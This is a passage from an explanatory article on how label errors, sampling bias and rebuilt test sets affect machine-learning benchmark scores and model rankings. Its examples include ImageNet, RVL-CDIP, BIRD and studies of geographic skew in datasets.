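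Benchmark builders can also correct the set of examples a screen selects before they publish it. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that show nothing but the labeled class according to both relabelings. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444 confirmed ones, far below their 79% on the whole validation set.

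## What label errors do to scores and rankings

How much wrong labels change a model's score depends on three numbers: the error share e, which is the share of test examples with a wrong label; the model's accuracy a on the correctly labeled examples; and the chance r that the model reproduces the recorded label on a mislabeled one. Then

original accuracy = (1 − e)a + er.

Replacing r with c, the chance that the model gives the right answer on a mislabeled example, gives its true accuracy on the same examples. Measured accuracy minus true accuracy is e(r − c), the label-noise bracket from the first section.

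### When errors reverse the order of two models

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and two invented models behave as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labeled examples (a) | 95% | 94% |
| Reproduces the wrong label (r) | 10% | 40% |
| Right answer on mislabeled examples (c) | 80% | 50% |
| Original accuracy | 90.75% | 91.30% |
| True accuracy | 94.25% | 91.80% |

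Model A is better on both kinds of example, yet B has the higher score. In general, B outscores a model A that is more accurate on the correctly labeled examples whenever

r_B − r_A > ((1 − e)/e) × (a_A − a_B).

If a share e = 5% of the labels are wrong, the factor (1 − e)/e is 19. To outscore model A, model B must reproduce the wrong labels more than 19 points more often for each point by which it trails on the correct ones. B trails by one point and reproduces the wrong labels 30 points more often, so it scores higher than A. A ten-point difference in r, the rate at which a model reproduces wrong labels, can overturn a lead of about 0.1 points if 1% of labels are wrong, 1.1 points if 10% are wrong, and 10 points if half are wrong.

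Label errors unrelated to the models do not change the models' expected ranking. Under uniform noise, a model has the same accuracy a on the mislabeled examples as on the rest, and its mistakes match the wrong labels only by chance. With K classes, it therefore matches the wrong label on a fraction r = (1 − a)/(K − 1) of the mislabeled examples. Putting this into the formula shows that the expected gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − eK/(K − 1). At a noise rate e of 5%, this factor is 0.90 for two classes and 0.95 for a thousand. The smaller gap makes it easier for the random choice of test examples to reverse the ranking.

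Label errors can therefore reverse the expected order of models only if some models reproduce those errors more than others do. That is plausible when the training labels come from the same workers and search queries as the test labels.

### Thirty-four ImageNet classifiers

Northcutt and colleagues measured the effect on 34 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They corrected the 1,428 validation images for which most workers preferred the class a model proposed, and dropped the 1,488 images for which workers did not settle on a single label. The classifiers' ranking stayed essentially the same.

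On the 1,428 mislabeled images alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking of the 34 models. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first.

| Network | Gives the old, wrong label | Gives the corrected label | Rank under old labels | Rank under corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
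| Xception | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |

The formula explains how both results can hold. The mislabeled images made up 2.9% of the corrected test set, and Xception reproduced their wrong labels about 11 percentage points more often than ResNet-18 did. At that error share, that difference can overturn a lead of only a third of a point.

Part of the inversion comes from the comparison itself, because a model that repeats the wrong label on an image cannot also give the right one. A ResNet-50 also helped select the images and proposed the new labels, which probably favours networks that behave like it. But the differences in the second column don't depend on the new labels, and they show that some networks had learned the labelers' mistakes much more than others. Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations but don't test which is correct. Larger networks may learn finer patterns in the training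 labels, including the mistakes, or researchers may have kept the designs that scored best on the original validation labels.

They then tested how common mislabeled images would have to be before the overall ranking changed. They removed correctly labeled images at random, which raised the share of originally mislabeled ones, and scored the models against the corrected labels. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%. On CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after a rise of only 5 percentage points, but that result is based on little data, because the workers had agreed on new labels for just 18 CIFAR-10 images.

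The 9% figure also depends on which trained versions of the networks one compares. In the versions from the PyTorch library, ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabeled images but trails by 6.4 points on the whole validation set, according to PyTorch's documentation. With those two numbers, the crossing would come at roughly 40%. The study also covered versions from another library, Keras, which score differently.

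The simulation by Northcutt and colleagues suggests that a smaller network might serve users better if they often meet the kind of image that ImageNet's workers got wrong. The simulated share of mislabeled images can only stand for how often users meet such images, because users' own photographs have no recorded labels for a model to reproduce. Northcutt and colleagues conclude more broadly that people with noisy data may be better off with smaller models. But the simulation doesn't show what happens when a company has noisy labels of its own, because those labels would contain different mistakes and the company would train its models on them.

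### Uneven gains from the new ImageNet labels

The complete relabeling by Volkov and colleagues raised every model's accuracy, but by very different amounts. All figures below exclude images with no valid class.

| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
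| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
| SigLIP2 | image-and-text model | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 |
| DINOv3 | supervised on ImageNet labels | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EVA-02 | supervised on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

The multimodal language models gained 5 to 6 points, and the supervised models gained at most 1.2. EVA-02 gained almost nothing because its original score already included points for matching wrong labels. Its accuracy on the correctly labeled images is too low to explain that score, which implies that it reproduced the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabeled images. It gave a valid answer on another third of them. GPT-5.4 gave a valid answer on 44%, although it was far less accurate than EVA-02 on the correctly labeled images.

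Valid answers on the mislabeled images could explain at most 3.8 of GPT-5.4's 5.1 points, even if the model never reproduced a wrong label. The rest must come from near-synonymous classes or from images whose old label was correct but incomplete, where the new scoring accepts any valid label.

Of the ten models tested, the top two and the bottom three kept their places. Among the middle five, EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth and SigLIP2 rose from sixth to fourth. These five were within about two points of each other under the old labels, so a difference of one and a half points in their gains under the new labels was enough to reorder them.

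### A score too high to be honest

RVL-CDIP, the standard test for classifying documents, consists of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. A model has to sort each page into one of 16 categories, such as letter, memo or invoice. LayoutLLM has the best published accuracy, 98.8%. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed every page and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong.

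A model that simply recognises documents could not score 98.8% if 10.5% of pages have wrong or ambiguous labels. Even if LayoutLLM were right on every correctly labeled page, it would have to match the recorded label on about 89% of the others to reach that score. The 10.5% includes the 1.5% of pages that fit more than one category, whose recorded labels may be acceptable. If those labels are counted as correct, a perfect classifier would score about 91%, plus whatever it matched by luck, and LayoutLLM would need to reproduce about 87% of the wrong labels.

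The error count depends on how the categories are defined. The benchmark's makers never published definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. They rejected 31% of the pages labeled "letter", and most of those they moved to another category became memos. A looser definition of "letter" would yield fewer errors, but the count would have to fall by nearly nine tenths before a model that doesn't reproduce the label errors could score 98.8%.

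Larson and Leach did not test LayoutLLM itself, but they saw the same behaviour in other models. On the 1,166 test pages they relabelled, LayoutLMv3, a widely used document model, predicted the old label 75.8% of the time and the new one 15.7%. A much simpler linear classifier that uses only word frequencies predicted the old label 56.8% of the time and the new one 34.6%.

Models also score well on RVL-CDIP partly because about 35.2% of its test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, often the same form filled in with different details. Larson and Leach's detector made no false matches on a sample they judged by hand, but it missed about one true match in six, so the real share is probably higher. Removing the near-duplicates from the test set lowered the accuracy of models trained on RVL-CDIP by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Image models that had never trained on it scored about the same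 without these pages, so the remaining pages were not simply harder.

Lawyers had also stamped an identification code on 92% of the pages. Pages with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, and a classifier that saw only the codes was 69% accurate. The codes helped most where the page itself gave little support for its label. Erasing them lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 test pages whose category the reviewers could not settle, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other pages.

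Correcting only the test labels narrowly reversed the ranking of two models. LayoutLMv3 fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, while a linear classifier that combined word counts with ready-made image features rose from 93.1% to 94.8%. Retraining both models on corrected labels put LayoutLMv3 ahead again, 97.5% to 97.1%.

Together, the faults lowered most scores. The 13 models that Larson and Leach retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher after the labels were corrected, the codes erased and the duplicated test pages removed. The faults interact, so subtracting an estimate for each one from a published score would give the wrong answer.

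### Whether surviving rankings make errors harmless

One defence of noisy benchmarks is that label errors don't matter because correcting them rarely changes which model comes out ahead. This assumes that rankings survive correction, that the surviving rankings are correct, and that the ranking is all anyone needs from a benchmark.

Rankings often survive label errors. As with the 34 ImageNet classifiers, the order of models barely changed on ImageNet-Hard after Guo corrected the labels, and in the audit of four medical benchmarks. The clearest counterexample comes from tests in which a model turns a question into an SQL database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the questions in a widely used subset of BIRD, the most popular of these tests. One question asks about pupils in grades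 1 to 12, but the official query also counts kindergarten pupils.

Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 AI agents on the old and new versions. Some agents moved by nine places, and CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. Before correction, the sample ranking had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534 questions, where 1 means identical orders. After correction it was 0.32. With only 16 agents, 0.32 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. But the small sample is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, since the same 100 questions reproduced the full ranking well before correction.

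The reversal condition predicts the different outcome on ImageNet. When about half of the questions are faulty, a model that reproduces the faults ten points more often than a rival can overcome a lead of about ten points. On the images that Northcutt and colleagues corrected, the same difference could overcome a lead of only 0.3 points.

A ranking can also hold up on a second test set because both sets contain similar errors. BIRD's official leaderboard uses a hidden test set, and its rankings seem to confirm those on the public questions. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of the same kind of benchmark, looked at pairs of systems that were too close to separate on the public questions. If the hidden set were clean and independent, those pairs should have kept their order only about half the time, but they kept it far more often. Shared errors are one explanation, since a system that benefits from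 them on one set would also benefit on the other. The audit may instead have overestimated the random error on the public questions, in which case the small differences were real.

A correction that misses most of the errors has the same weakness. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that they had found less than a third of ImageNet's label errors, so the ranking of the 34 classifiers, which their correction left unchanged, might still change under a full correction.

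The top models on a leaderboard may be too close to rank reliably. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured how much ranks vary when a benchmark's tasks are redrawn at random. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading models could each plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth, and two models tied at ninth and tenth could rank anywhere from fifth to 21st. These ranges account only for the choice of tasks, not for faulty tests. When the leading models are this close, a small difference in how often they reproduce the benchmark's errors can decide which one ranks first.

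Label errors can make a score misleading even when the ranking of models is correct. A model could reach the published 98.8% on RVL-CDIP only by repeating wrong labels, so that score doesn't show that document classification is almost solved or that a buyer can expect about one mistake per hundred pages.

### More labels or cleaner labels

If the only goal is to rank models, cleaning the labels may not be the best use of money. Benchmark builders commonly collect several labels per example and keep the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, under certain conditions and with a large enough budget, the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to buy one label each for as many examples as possible.

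Suppose a builder has a budget of 1,500 labels, each correct 80% of the time and wrong at random. The builder could label 1,500 examples once or 500 examples three times. The majority of three labels is correct 89.6% of the time. With two classes, the shrinking factor is 2q − 1 when a share q of the labels is correct, so a real lead of one point becomes an expected 0.60 points with single labels and 0.79 points with majority labels. Majority voting makes the expected lead 1.32 times as large, but using a third as many examples makes the random error √3, or about 1.73, times as large. The smaller, cleaner test is therefore more likely to rank the wrong classifier first.

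Dorner and Hardt prove the result only for large budgets. For small budgets, they computed the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of classifier accuracy, the better classifier's lead and label quality, and one label per example was always best. They also extend the argument to benchmarks with many classifiers. If the best classifier is 85% accurate, its rivals are 75% accurate and each label is correct 75% of the time, 1,500 examples with one label each are enough to pick out the best classifier from more than 17 rivals with 95% confidence.

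This contradicts earlier advice from Recht and colleagues, who suggested paying experts to label test sets, and from Northcutt and colleagues, who recommend spending more of the labeling budget on the test set's quality, even if the training labels suffer. The disagreement is mostly about what kind of errors the labels contain. The proof assumes that labels are at least as accurate on the examples that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right. A classifier that has learned the labelers' mistakes can make this assumption false.

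For example, suppose only the better classifier is right on 5% of examples and only the worse one is right on 4%, a true lead of one point. If the labels are correct on 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, the better classifier's expected lead is 0.4 × 5 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 points. Adding more examples with one label each would only make the wrong result more certain. Collecting several labels per example would restore the right order in this case, because the majority label is correct for most examples in both groups. It would not help with the two desert snakes if most lay annotators choose the wrong one, because those need an annotator who can tell them apart.

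Dorner and Hardt note that several labels per example may also be worth buying if unlabeled examples are expensive, or if the goal is to measure a model's exact accuracy rather than its rank. They recommend first collecting several labels on a small sample to find out where the instructions are unclear and which annotators have the necessary expertise. Their proof covers only tasks with two classes. They leave open whether one label per example is still best for tasks with more classes, such as ImageNet, which has a thousand.

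## Sampling bias: how a dataset differs from the world it stands for

Even if every label in a benchmark is correct, its score can mislead users whose cases differ from the examples collected. To tell whether this sampling bias exists and how large it is, one must first state the target population (p in the earlier formula).

### Biased relative to what

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, acknowledge that an unbiased picture of the visual world means little without a specified observer and task. A wandering bird, for example, sees a different world from a wandering person. One could even argue that the data are never at fault, and that any "bias" comes from people using them for a purpose they don't suit. A collection of furniture photographs is a poor sample of the visual world but may be ideal for a furniture shop.

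The premise is correct, and the formula already allows for it, because p is whatever population the user has in mind. But the conclusion holds only for datasets that nobody claims represent anything wider. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes benchmark bias as miscalibration, in which an instrument fits a different distribution from the one its makers intended. Its example is a benchmark marketed as a test of facts about the world, although most of its questions concern the West. By contrast, *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) notes that the makers of GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, say they do not claim it represents the questions scientists meet in practice. A GPQA score misleads only when someone treats it as a forecast of how useful a model will be in a laboratory.

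Sampling bias is hard to measure directly because any sample of the world used for comparison may have its own bias. Torralba and Efros therefore compared datasets with each other. A direct comparison is possible where an independent count of the target population exists, such as a census.

### Four kinds of sampling bias

Torralba and Efros name four sources of bias in image datasets: selection, capture, category and the negative set.

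Selection bias concerns which scenes and objects get into a dataset, and it is hard to avoid even for people who try. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, used stratified sampling to spread its street images across the world. But only 148 of about 6,150 images (2.4%) came from Africa, because the platforms that supplied them have few images of African streets.

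Capture bias comes from how people take pictures. Photographers tend to put the object in the centre, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. About 91% of the street images in *From Pixels to Places* show daylight. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether image generators can reproduce the look of a particular city block, deliberately excludes night pictures and lists this among its biases.

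Category bias concerns the meaning of a dataset's labels. One annotator may label as "grass" what another labels as "lawn". Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, labels many objects by function, so a straw mat can appear under "bed" and pots for cooling food under "refrigerator". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds a second label to each photograph, so the mat is labeled both as an object used for sleeping and as a straw mat.

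Negative-set bias is bias in a dataset's examples of what the target object is not. A car detector learns from pictures of cars and pictures of other things, and no dataset can hold more than a tiny sample of the other things. If every boat in a dataset is on water and few pictures show water without a boat, a classifier can identify boats by detecting water. The test set for the plant app in the first section contains only garden plants, so it can't show what the app does with a photograph of a plastic flower.

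Torralba and Efros measured this effect with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a model ranks the examples containing the object above the rest. They trained a car detector on each of six datasets and tested it twice on that dataset's cars, first mixed with the dataset's own non-cars and then with non-cars from all six. Average precision fell by 16% to 20% on three of the datasets. It did not fall on ImageNet, whose non-cars were more varied.

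Better image features did not remove the problem. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) used features from a deep neural network to train a cow classifier on a dataset called MSRCORID. The classifier scored 97.7 on MSRCORID's test images and 14.1 on Pascal VOC's. When the test kept Pascal's cows but replaced its non-cows with MSRCORID's, the score rose to 69.4. Each test contained only 18 cows, so the numbers are rough, but most of the loss came from unfamiliar non-cows.

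### Label noise and changes in the world

Category bias and label noise can look alike, since both leave a picture with a label that some people would reject. They differ in whose definition the label breaks. Labeling the straw mat a curtain would be an error under any definition, but labeling it a bed is correct under Dollar Street's own definition and causes trouble only for users who define "bed" more narrowly. Relabeling by the dataset's own rules would therefore not change the label.

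A benchmark can also go wrong because the world changes after it is made. If a quiz asks who leads a country and an election then changes the leader, an answer that was correct when written becomes label noise. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable share of the answers in several factual benchmarks were out of date. Newer models tended to lose more points on these questions because they more often gave the current answer. New labels would fix the questions, but more careful sampling would not have prevented the problem. Changes in the world can also create sampling bias. Phones and cars no longer look as they did in 2012, so a set of photographs that matched its target population then may no longer do so.

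### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each dataset and basic features such as colour thumbnails and edge directions. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. If the datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier would have done little better than guessing.

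The datasets differ partly for a harmless reason: some were meant to show city streets and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the images of five datasets. The classifier identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe.

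They then tested whether these differences matter to a model that has to recognise things. They trained classifiers to find images containing a car, using one dataset at a time, and tested each on all six:

| Test images from | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
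| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Average precision fell by about half, from 53.4 to 27.5. Differences in difficulty between the test sets can't explain this, because each row compares models on the same images. Caltech-101 and MSRC, which mostly show one object in the middle of the picture, had the largest drops. Without them, the average still fell from 38.7 to 22.8.

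Torralba and Efros argue that some gaps between a dataset and the world are too wide for any learning algorithm to overcome. If a dataset's cars are all racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will conclude that a family car seen from the side belongs to the same class. They are answering the objection that the algorithms are to blame. People learn to see in narrow surroundings and still recognise cars elsewhere, so a good enough algorithm might do the same.

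### The game on web-scale collections

Image collections grew enormously over the next decade, partly in the hope that size and variety would reduce bias. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game of naming the dataset an image came from, using three of these collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, both from the wider web. A neural network trained on a million images from each named the right source for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

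Liu and He tested two uninteresting explanations for the network's accuracy. To see whether it was memorising images, they split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets and trained a network to tell them apart. It did no better than chance on new images. To see whether the network relied on invisible traces, such as those left by file compression, they blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours. Accuracy fell but stayed above 75%. It was still 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network had found differences beyond such traces.

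Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that Liu and He missed the most important trace, which comes from resizing. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to the same format leaves marks that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained networks to identify which collection an image came from, then tested them on computer-generated textures with no content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures made at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, which has many images of that size. Networks trained only on the marks left by resizing, with the picture subtracted, reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the pictures.

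Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measurement. A model trained without dataset names turns each image into a list of numbers that reflects its content, an algorithm sorts the images into three groups, and the researchers check how well the groups match the three sources. The match was 47%, not far above chance. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy, so it can detect large differences in content. They conclude that the game greatly overstates how much the collections differ in content.

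Their experiments show that a network can identify an image's source dataset from image size, which seriously weakens the 84.7% figure. They don't show that the datasets' content differs as little as the 47% figure suggests. When they shrank the images and enlarged them again to disrupt traces of their original size, their networks still scored 68% to 72%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) had earlier replaced each image with a model-written caption, and a classifier given only the captions named the right source 64% to 66% of the time.

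Grouping also misses some differences that affect scores. Suppose 60% of the pictures in one dataset and 40% in another show outdoor scenes. Sorting the pictures perfectly into outdoor and indoor would match their source datasets only 60% of the time, against 50% for chance, so the datasets would look almost alike. Yet a model that is 30 points more accurate on outdoor scenes than on indoor ones would score 6 points higher on the first dataset.

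The guessing game has the opposite weakness, because it also picks up differences that don't affect a model's accuracy. With two equally large datasets, the best possible guesser correctly identifies which dataset an example came from (1 + d)/2 of the time, where d is the share of one dataset that would have to be replaced to make it match the other. If the same labeling rules apply to both, a model's accuracy on the two can't differ by more than d, but it can differ by much less. In an extreme case, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp's images with software that left the content unchanged, and a trained network could tell the copies from the originals 95% of the time.

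Zeng and colleagues agree with Saleknia and Sabokrou on the remaining differences. Both groups find many outdoor scenes in YFCC and many product pictures and graphics in DataComp. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these differences come from the datasets' sources and filters. People post holidays and landscapes on Flickr, where YFCC's images come from, while DataComp's makers kept images similar to ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object.

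### Who and where is missing

Datasets can resemble each other and still all leave out the same places, so comparing them with each other may not reveal the gap. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) looked up where the images in ImageNet and Google's Open Images came from. Of the images they could locate, about 45% in ImageNet and more than 32% in Open Images were from the United States. China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied 1% to 2% each.

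They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street photographs of 117 kinds of household object from homes in different countries. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's five best guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. All five commercial systems mistook a bar of soap in a Nepalese home for food.

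DeVries and colleagues name the search method as one cause of the gap. Most collectors started with English search terms, and a Flickr search for "wedding" returns different pictures from a search for the Hindi word. But part of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels. A system that sees a clay pot and answers "pot" is marked wrong if the label is "refrigerator", and mismatches like this are more common for poorer homes.

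Those results describe systems from 2019, but the data are still skewed. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied three web-scale collections of captioned images that developers use for training. They used a language model to infer each image's country from place names in English captions on 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and beaches. Of the images with an identified country, 48.0% came from the United States, Britain and Canada, 3.8% from all of Africa and 1.8% from South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three collections. More than half of the captions named no place, and those images may be distributed differently across countries.

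Basu and colleagues also compared countries' shares of the pictures with real quantities where they could find them, which makes the target population explicit. For pictures of houses, they used the number of houses in each country, and 47.5% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share that their number of houses implied.

Text benchmarks have a similar skew. Kraft and colleagues examined 20 popular question-answering datasets by linking the people and places in them to entries in Wikidata, a public database. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data. Men outnumbered women by a wide margin in all the benchmarks based on Wikipedia, including DROP, whose passages are football game summaries and history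 articles. Of the 30 benchmarks whose papers they read, 29 were only in English.

Whether these counts show bias depends on the target population. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, so its 56% American share may be about right for a product that serves English-speaking searchers in the United States, but it is far too high if a developer reports the score as a measure of general knowledge. Kraft and colleagues suspect that the skew reflects the benchmarks' makers, many of whom work at North American institutions. They could not test this, because 17 of the 29 papers that involved annotators gave no information about who the annotators were.

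Sampling bias is easier to measure in medicine, because health services count their patients. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified more than 18,000 questions from health benchmarks. Only 4.6% mentioned a patient over 65, although Americans of that age visit doctors' offices three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. Questions that don't mention an age may apply to older patients too, so 4.6% probably underestimates their share. Some diseases are more clearly underrepresented. Malaria appeared in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, although the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year. If a model answered 80% of the 39 malaria questions correctly, its score would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the benchmarks provide little information about how well it handles malaria.

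### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose the company behind the plant app in the first section responds to sampling bias by collecting more web pictures. With correct labels, its model scored 91.5% on web pictures and 81.0% on users' pictures, fewer of which were clear.

| Web pictures collected | Expected score | 95% margin of error | Expected error for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.5% | ±1.7 points | 10.5 points |
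| 10,000 | 91.5% | ±0.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 100,000 | 91.5% | ±0.2 points | 10.5 points |

The larger sample only makes the company more confident in the wrong number. Statisticians express the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. A random sample of n user pictures has a typical error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / n), which equals 10.5 points when n is about 14. The 100,000 web pictures are therefore about as accurate as 14 randomly chosen user pictures.

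*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey typically had 25,000 responses and overestimated vaccination by 37% on average. The smaller one typically had 2,700 responses but was designed to be representative, and its average error was 14%.

If the company knows that 60% of its users' pictures are clear, it can weight the results for clear and poor pictures accordingly and recover the right answer, 81.0%. But this works only for differences that somebody has noticed and measured, and only if the sample contains some of every kind of picture. If every picture was taken by day, for example, weighting the results can't show how the model does at night.

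Adding data from different sources helps more than adding data from the same one. In Basu and colleagues' study, South America's share was 1.8% in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones. Liu and He trained models on six image collections separately and on an equal mixture of all six, keeping the total number of images the same. The model trained on each collection did best on that collection, but the model trained on the mixture had the lowest average error across all six.

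## Whether results hold on newly collected data

Few developers can draw a fair sample of their target population, but researchers can collect a second sample and check whether results from the first still hold. The scores may hold, so that a model that gets 83% on the old images gets about 83% on the new ones. If the scores change, the order of the models may still stay the same. A new method, such as a better network design, may also help again when people train or fine-tune models on different data. Someone buying a finished product needs the score to hold, while a hospital that plans to train its own model cares mainly about whether the method helps.

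### Two rebuilt test sets

Torralba and Efros had found large drops in performance between datasets, but their datasets differed by design. Recht and colleagues tried to change nothing except the images. Ideally, they would have used examples that the original collectors had set aside at random and kept hidden. They knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they repeated the original collection procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same parent collection, and two graduate students on the team followed the original labeling instructions. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and had Mechanical Turk workers pick out the ones that showed each class. The result was ImageNet-V2, with ten images per class.

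Every model scored lower on the new images:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
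| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on newly collected test data for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but their ranking barely changed. A linear fit predicts a model's new ImageNet accuracy well, as 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. The slope for CIFAR-10 is 1.69.

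Random error is too small to explain these drops in accuracy. Years of tuning against the same test images are also an unlikely cause, because the newest models had the most opportunity for such tuning and their accuracy dropped the least.

Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people had chosen the images lowered the scores. For each candidate image, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same candidates. The version in the table matches the selection frequencies of the original images, and its average frequency is 73%. The second includes only images with a frequency of at least 70%. Its average is 85%, and models scored only 3.2 points lower on it than on the original test set. The third uses the most frequently selected images in each class,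 and models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original. The choice among these three defensible rules changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and best convolutional networks that followed AlexNet.

### How noisy votes made the new images harder

Matching the selection frequencies should have made the two test sets equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why it did not.

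An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would accept it. About ten workers saw each image, so the recorded frequency is an unbiased but noisy estimate. This noise causes a problem when researchers match images from two pools of different quality. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of checking, so most of them are clear examples of their class. The new candidates were raw search results, many of them doubtful, so a candidate with a high recorded frequency has a fair chance of being a doubtful image that got favorable votes by luck.

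Suppose that workers accept clear images 80% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, and that clear images make up 90% of ImageNet but only 30% of the new candidates. A clear image has a 30.2% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and a doubtful one has a 4.4% chance. Among images with eight votes, only 1.6% of those from ImageNet are doubtful, compared with 25% of those from the new candidates. Both groups have a recorded acceptance rate of 80%, but their true average rates are 79.5% for ImageNet and 72.4% for the new candidates.

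Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a simplified case in which the frequencies in both pools follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for proportions. If n workers judge each image, the rebuilt set behaves like a blend of the two pools, with a share

n / (n + α + β)

having ImageNet's quality and the rest having the quality of the raw candidates. The numbers α and β describe the shape of the candidate pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers leave 29% of the blend at raw quality, and forty workers still leave 9%.

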